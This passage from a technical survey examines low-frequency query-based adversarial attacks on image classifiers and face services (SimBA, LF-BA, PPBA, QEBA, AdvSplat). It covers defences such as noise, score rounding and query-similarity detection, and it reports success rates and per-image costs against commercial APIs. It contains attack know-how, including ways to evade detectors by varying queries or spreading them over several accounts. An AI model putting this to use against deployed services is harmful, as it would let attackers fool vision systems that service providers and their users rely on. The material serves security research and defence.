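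Noise can be even more damaging to label-only attacks that send many queries close to the decision boundary. In offline tests of QEBA, Li and colleagues set the length of each test step to the current distance divided by 150,528. At a distance of 12.27, that is less than 0.0001. Input noise of 0.01 per pixel value would move the image across the boundary and back at random, so the labels would give the attacker almost no information about the step. The attacker would have to use much longer steps, which make the gradient estimate less accurate when the boundary is curved.

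These figures were calculated, not measured. The papers that introduced LF-BA, SimBA, PPBA and QEBA do not test targets that add random noise. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, random resizing and padding did little to stop finished adversarial images. But a finished image has to work under only one random draw, while a query-based attack has to deal with a new draw at every comparison.

Randomisation can also reduce accuracy. In the driving study, it reduced the distance error for vehicles within 20 metres from 34.45 to 5.04 metres under the strongest attack. But on frames with weak noise, it made the estimates for vehicles 60 to 80 metres away about 24 metres too short.

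### Coarser or withheld scores

Rounding the scores can stop SimBA even without added noise. Suppose 234 accepted steps, about the average for SimBA-DCT on ResNet-50, lower the score from 0.9 to 0.3. An average step then lowers it by 0.0026. If the service rounds to two decimal places, most of these steps leave the reported score unchanged. SimBA discards them and returns to the previous image each time, so small gains cannot add up. An attacker can take longer steps or change many coefficients at once to change the rounded score, but this usually makes the perturbation larger.

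If a provider returns only labels, the attacker must use a label-only method. On ResNet-50, the median query count for label-only LF-BA was about twice that for score-based SimBA-DCT, even though LF-BA's perturbation was four times as large. Withholding scores therefore makes an attack need more queries or a more visible perturbation, but does not prevent it.

How much hiding the scores affects customers depends on how they use them. A company that sends uncertain images to a human reviewer needs to know how confident the classifier is, but someone unlocking a phone with their face does not. Li and colleagues point out in the QEBA paper that platforms usually give scores to developers, while users of the finished application see only the decision.

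### Detecting an attack in progress

A provider can store a compact fingerprint of each image and look for customers who send many nearly identical images, which is what happens in a search attack. Using low frequencies does not hide this pattern, because a SimBA-DCT step changes each pixel by less than half a brightness level.

The benefit of detecting similar queries depends on how quickly the provider reacts. Blocking a customer after 50 similar images would stop SimBA-DCT in most cases. But DPAttack succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries on ResNet-50, although with a fairly loose limit on the perturbation. A more sensitive detector would catch more attacks but also block more honest customers, such as those who upload video frames or several photographs of the same product. The provider also has to store information about its customers' images, which raises privacy concerns.

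Attackers can try to evade a detector that looks for similar queries by making their queries less alike or spreading them over several accounts. Both make the attack harder, but we can't tell how much harder from the query counts in the papers on LF-BA, SimBA, PPBA and QEBA, because none of these papers tests its attack against such a detector.

### Tests on commercial services

The tests on live services date from 2018 to 2020. In the largest-coefficient experiments, the researchers attacked a network trained by a Google platform, but they downloaded it first, so this was not a test of a live service.

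| Year | Service and attack | Rule for success | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google Cloud Vision, LF-BA | a new top label from outside the original list; mean squared error at most 0.001 | examples | no success rate |
| 2019 | Google Cloud Vision, SimBA | the original top three labels disappear | 50 images | 70% after 5,000 calls |
| 2019 | Google Cloud Vision, LF-BA | L2 norm no larger than the largest in a successful SimBA attack | 50 images | 25% after 5,000 calls |
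| 2020 | Google Cloud Vision, PPBA | the original top three labels disappear; L-infinity limit of 16/255 | 50 images | 84%; mean of 314 queries for successes |
| 2020 | Face++ face comparison, QEBA | judged by size of perturbation | one pair | no success rate |
| 2020 | Microsoft Azure face detection, QEBA | judged by size of perturbation | one pair | no success rate |

In the first test, LF-BA changed the top label of a dog photograph from "dog breed" to "close-up". Guo and colleagues describe the perturbation as fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The pixel version had not produced a small enough perturbation after 8,000. The test used one image, so it does not measure how often the attack works.

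The later Google tests used confidence scores. Google returned scores only for its top labels, so the attackers tried to lower the highest score among the original top three until all three were gone from the list. Unlike making an ImageNet classifier choose a wrong class, this does not necessarily make the whole description wrong. In one SimBA example, the top labels for a picture of camera equipment became "weapon" and "gun", at 94% each. But Google had already listed "gun" at 61% and "weapon" at 53% for the original picture, and "optical instrument" was still on the list after the attack.

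It is also unclear whether the 70% result applies to attacks on transform coefficients. Guo and colleagues call the attack in this test "SimBA", the name they use elsewhere for the pixel version, and do not specify which patterns it used. The gap between 70% and 25% is too large to be chance, but LF-BA used only labels, while SimBA also used scores.

Li and colleagues used much larger steps for PPBA on Google than in their other tests. If the attack searched 1,500 coefficients, as it did on ResNet-50, its first step had an L2 norm of about 3.2, which is more than SimBA-DCT's average total perturbation on that network. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit of 16/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 24. SimBA had no fixed limit, but its norm would stay below about 12 after 5,000 queries at its usual step size and 1.5 queries per pattern.

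The mean of 314 queries leaves out the eight images on which PPBA failed. If each of those used 2,000 queries, the budget in the other PPBA experiments, the mean over all 50 images would be about 584. The published success rates are not a sound basis for ranking the attacks, because the difference between 84% and 70% is only seven images out of 50, which could be due to chance even under equal conditions. The tests also used different samples, and Google may have changed its classifier between them.

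They do show that the attacks were affordable. At the 2019 price, 5,000 calls cost $7.50 per image, and PPBA's average success cost $0.47.

The QEBA tests on face services used only yes-or-no decisions. On Face++, the attacker started from a photograph of a man and moved it towards one of a woman, while the service still had to match the result to the man. Li and colleagues counted a confidence above 50% as a match. On Azure, the attacker started from a picture of a cat and moved it towards the woman's face while the service still detected no face.

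The attack with pixel noise made little progress on Face++, where its images still showed two pairs of eyes after more than 6,000 queries. On Azure, its images kept the outline of the cat's ears behind the woman's head. The QEBA versions produced smaller and smoother perturbations. This agrees with the ImageNet results, but one pair of images per service is not enough to compare low-frequency DCT noise with the other kinds of smooth noise.

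Both services accepted only images with 8-bit pixel values. Rounding a very faint wave to these values leaves a few isolated jumps instead of a smooth pattern, so the service receives a different change from the one used in the gradient formula. Li and colleagues solved this by rounding each image before sending it and estimating the gradient from the change that remained. Laboratory tests that use unrounded images avoid this problem and can make an attack look more practical than it is.

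All of these results are at least six years old. They show that low-frequency attacks worked on commercial services at the time, but they give no reliable success rate for the versions running in October 2026.

### Newer models and other tasks

The original tests of LF-BA, SimBA and PPBA used convolutional networks, except for Google's classifier, whose architecture is undisclosed. More recent tests of DPAttack include a vision transformer and a large CLIP model, and they show that low-frequency information can still help against newer architectures. These results do not carry over directly to SimBA-DCT or PPBA, because DPAttack searches differently and mainly limits the L-infinity norm.

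Chen and colleagues tested SimBA and other attacks on YOLOv8, a network that finds and labels objects in images. They restricted the network to stop signs and measured its mean average precision, a score that combines how many signs it finds with how many of its detections are correct. Random noise reduced this score to 70.5%, and a simple gradient attack to 72.7%. They report that these two attacks had the largest effect, so SimBA did less damage than random noise.

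That comparison doesn't show that SimBA is weak in general. Chen and colleagues don't report whether SimBA used pixels or DCT patterns, or how many queries it sent, and the attacks' perturbations may have differed in size. A detector also scores many possible objects at once, so lowering one confidence score may not stop it from detecting a sign.

They also tried to repair attacked images with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step. The detector then scored 99.5% on the SimBA images. This is one of the weak tests described earlier, because they repaired the images only after the attack was finished. The repair took one to two seconds per image, which is too long for a moving car.

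*AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of search to a task without classes. It attacks networks that turn a few photographs into a 3D scene made of soft, coloured ellipsoids, from which a computer can draw new views. The attacker makes small changes to the photographs so that the reconstruction fails.

AdvSplat divides each photograph into equal blocks, applies the DCT to every block and changes only the lowest-frequency coefficients. If a block has $n$ by $n$ pixels and the attack changes an $s$ by $s$ corner of its coefficients, the search space shrinks to $s^2/n^2$ of its original size, or 1/16 when $n=8$ and $s=2$. One version estimates a gradient with NES. The other uses CMA-ES, which draws candidate perturbations from a normal distribution and keeps adjusting the distribution towards the best ones.

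Both versions try to increase the difference between the photographs and the views that the network reconstructs from the same positions. The loss combines the mean squared error with a learned measure of visual similarity. Qiao and colleagues report that the attack seriously disrupts reconstructions on several datasets with changes they call imperceptible. Because the network does not assign classes, they measure how much the reconstructions deteriorate rather than how often an attack succeeds. The changes may not be smooth across the whole photograph, because a block DCT can leave edges between blocks.
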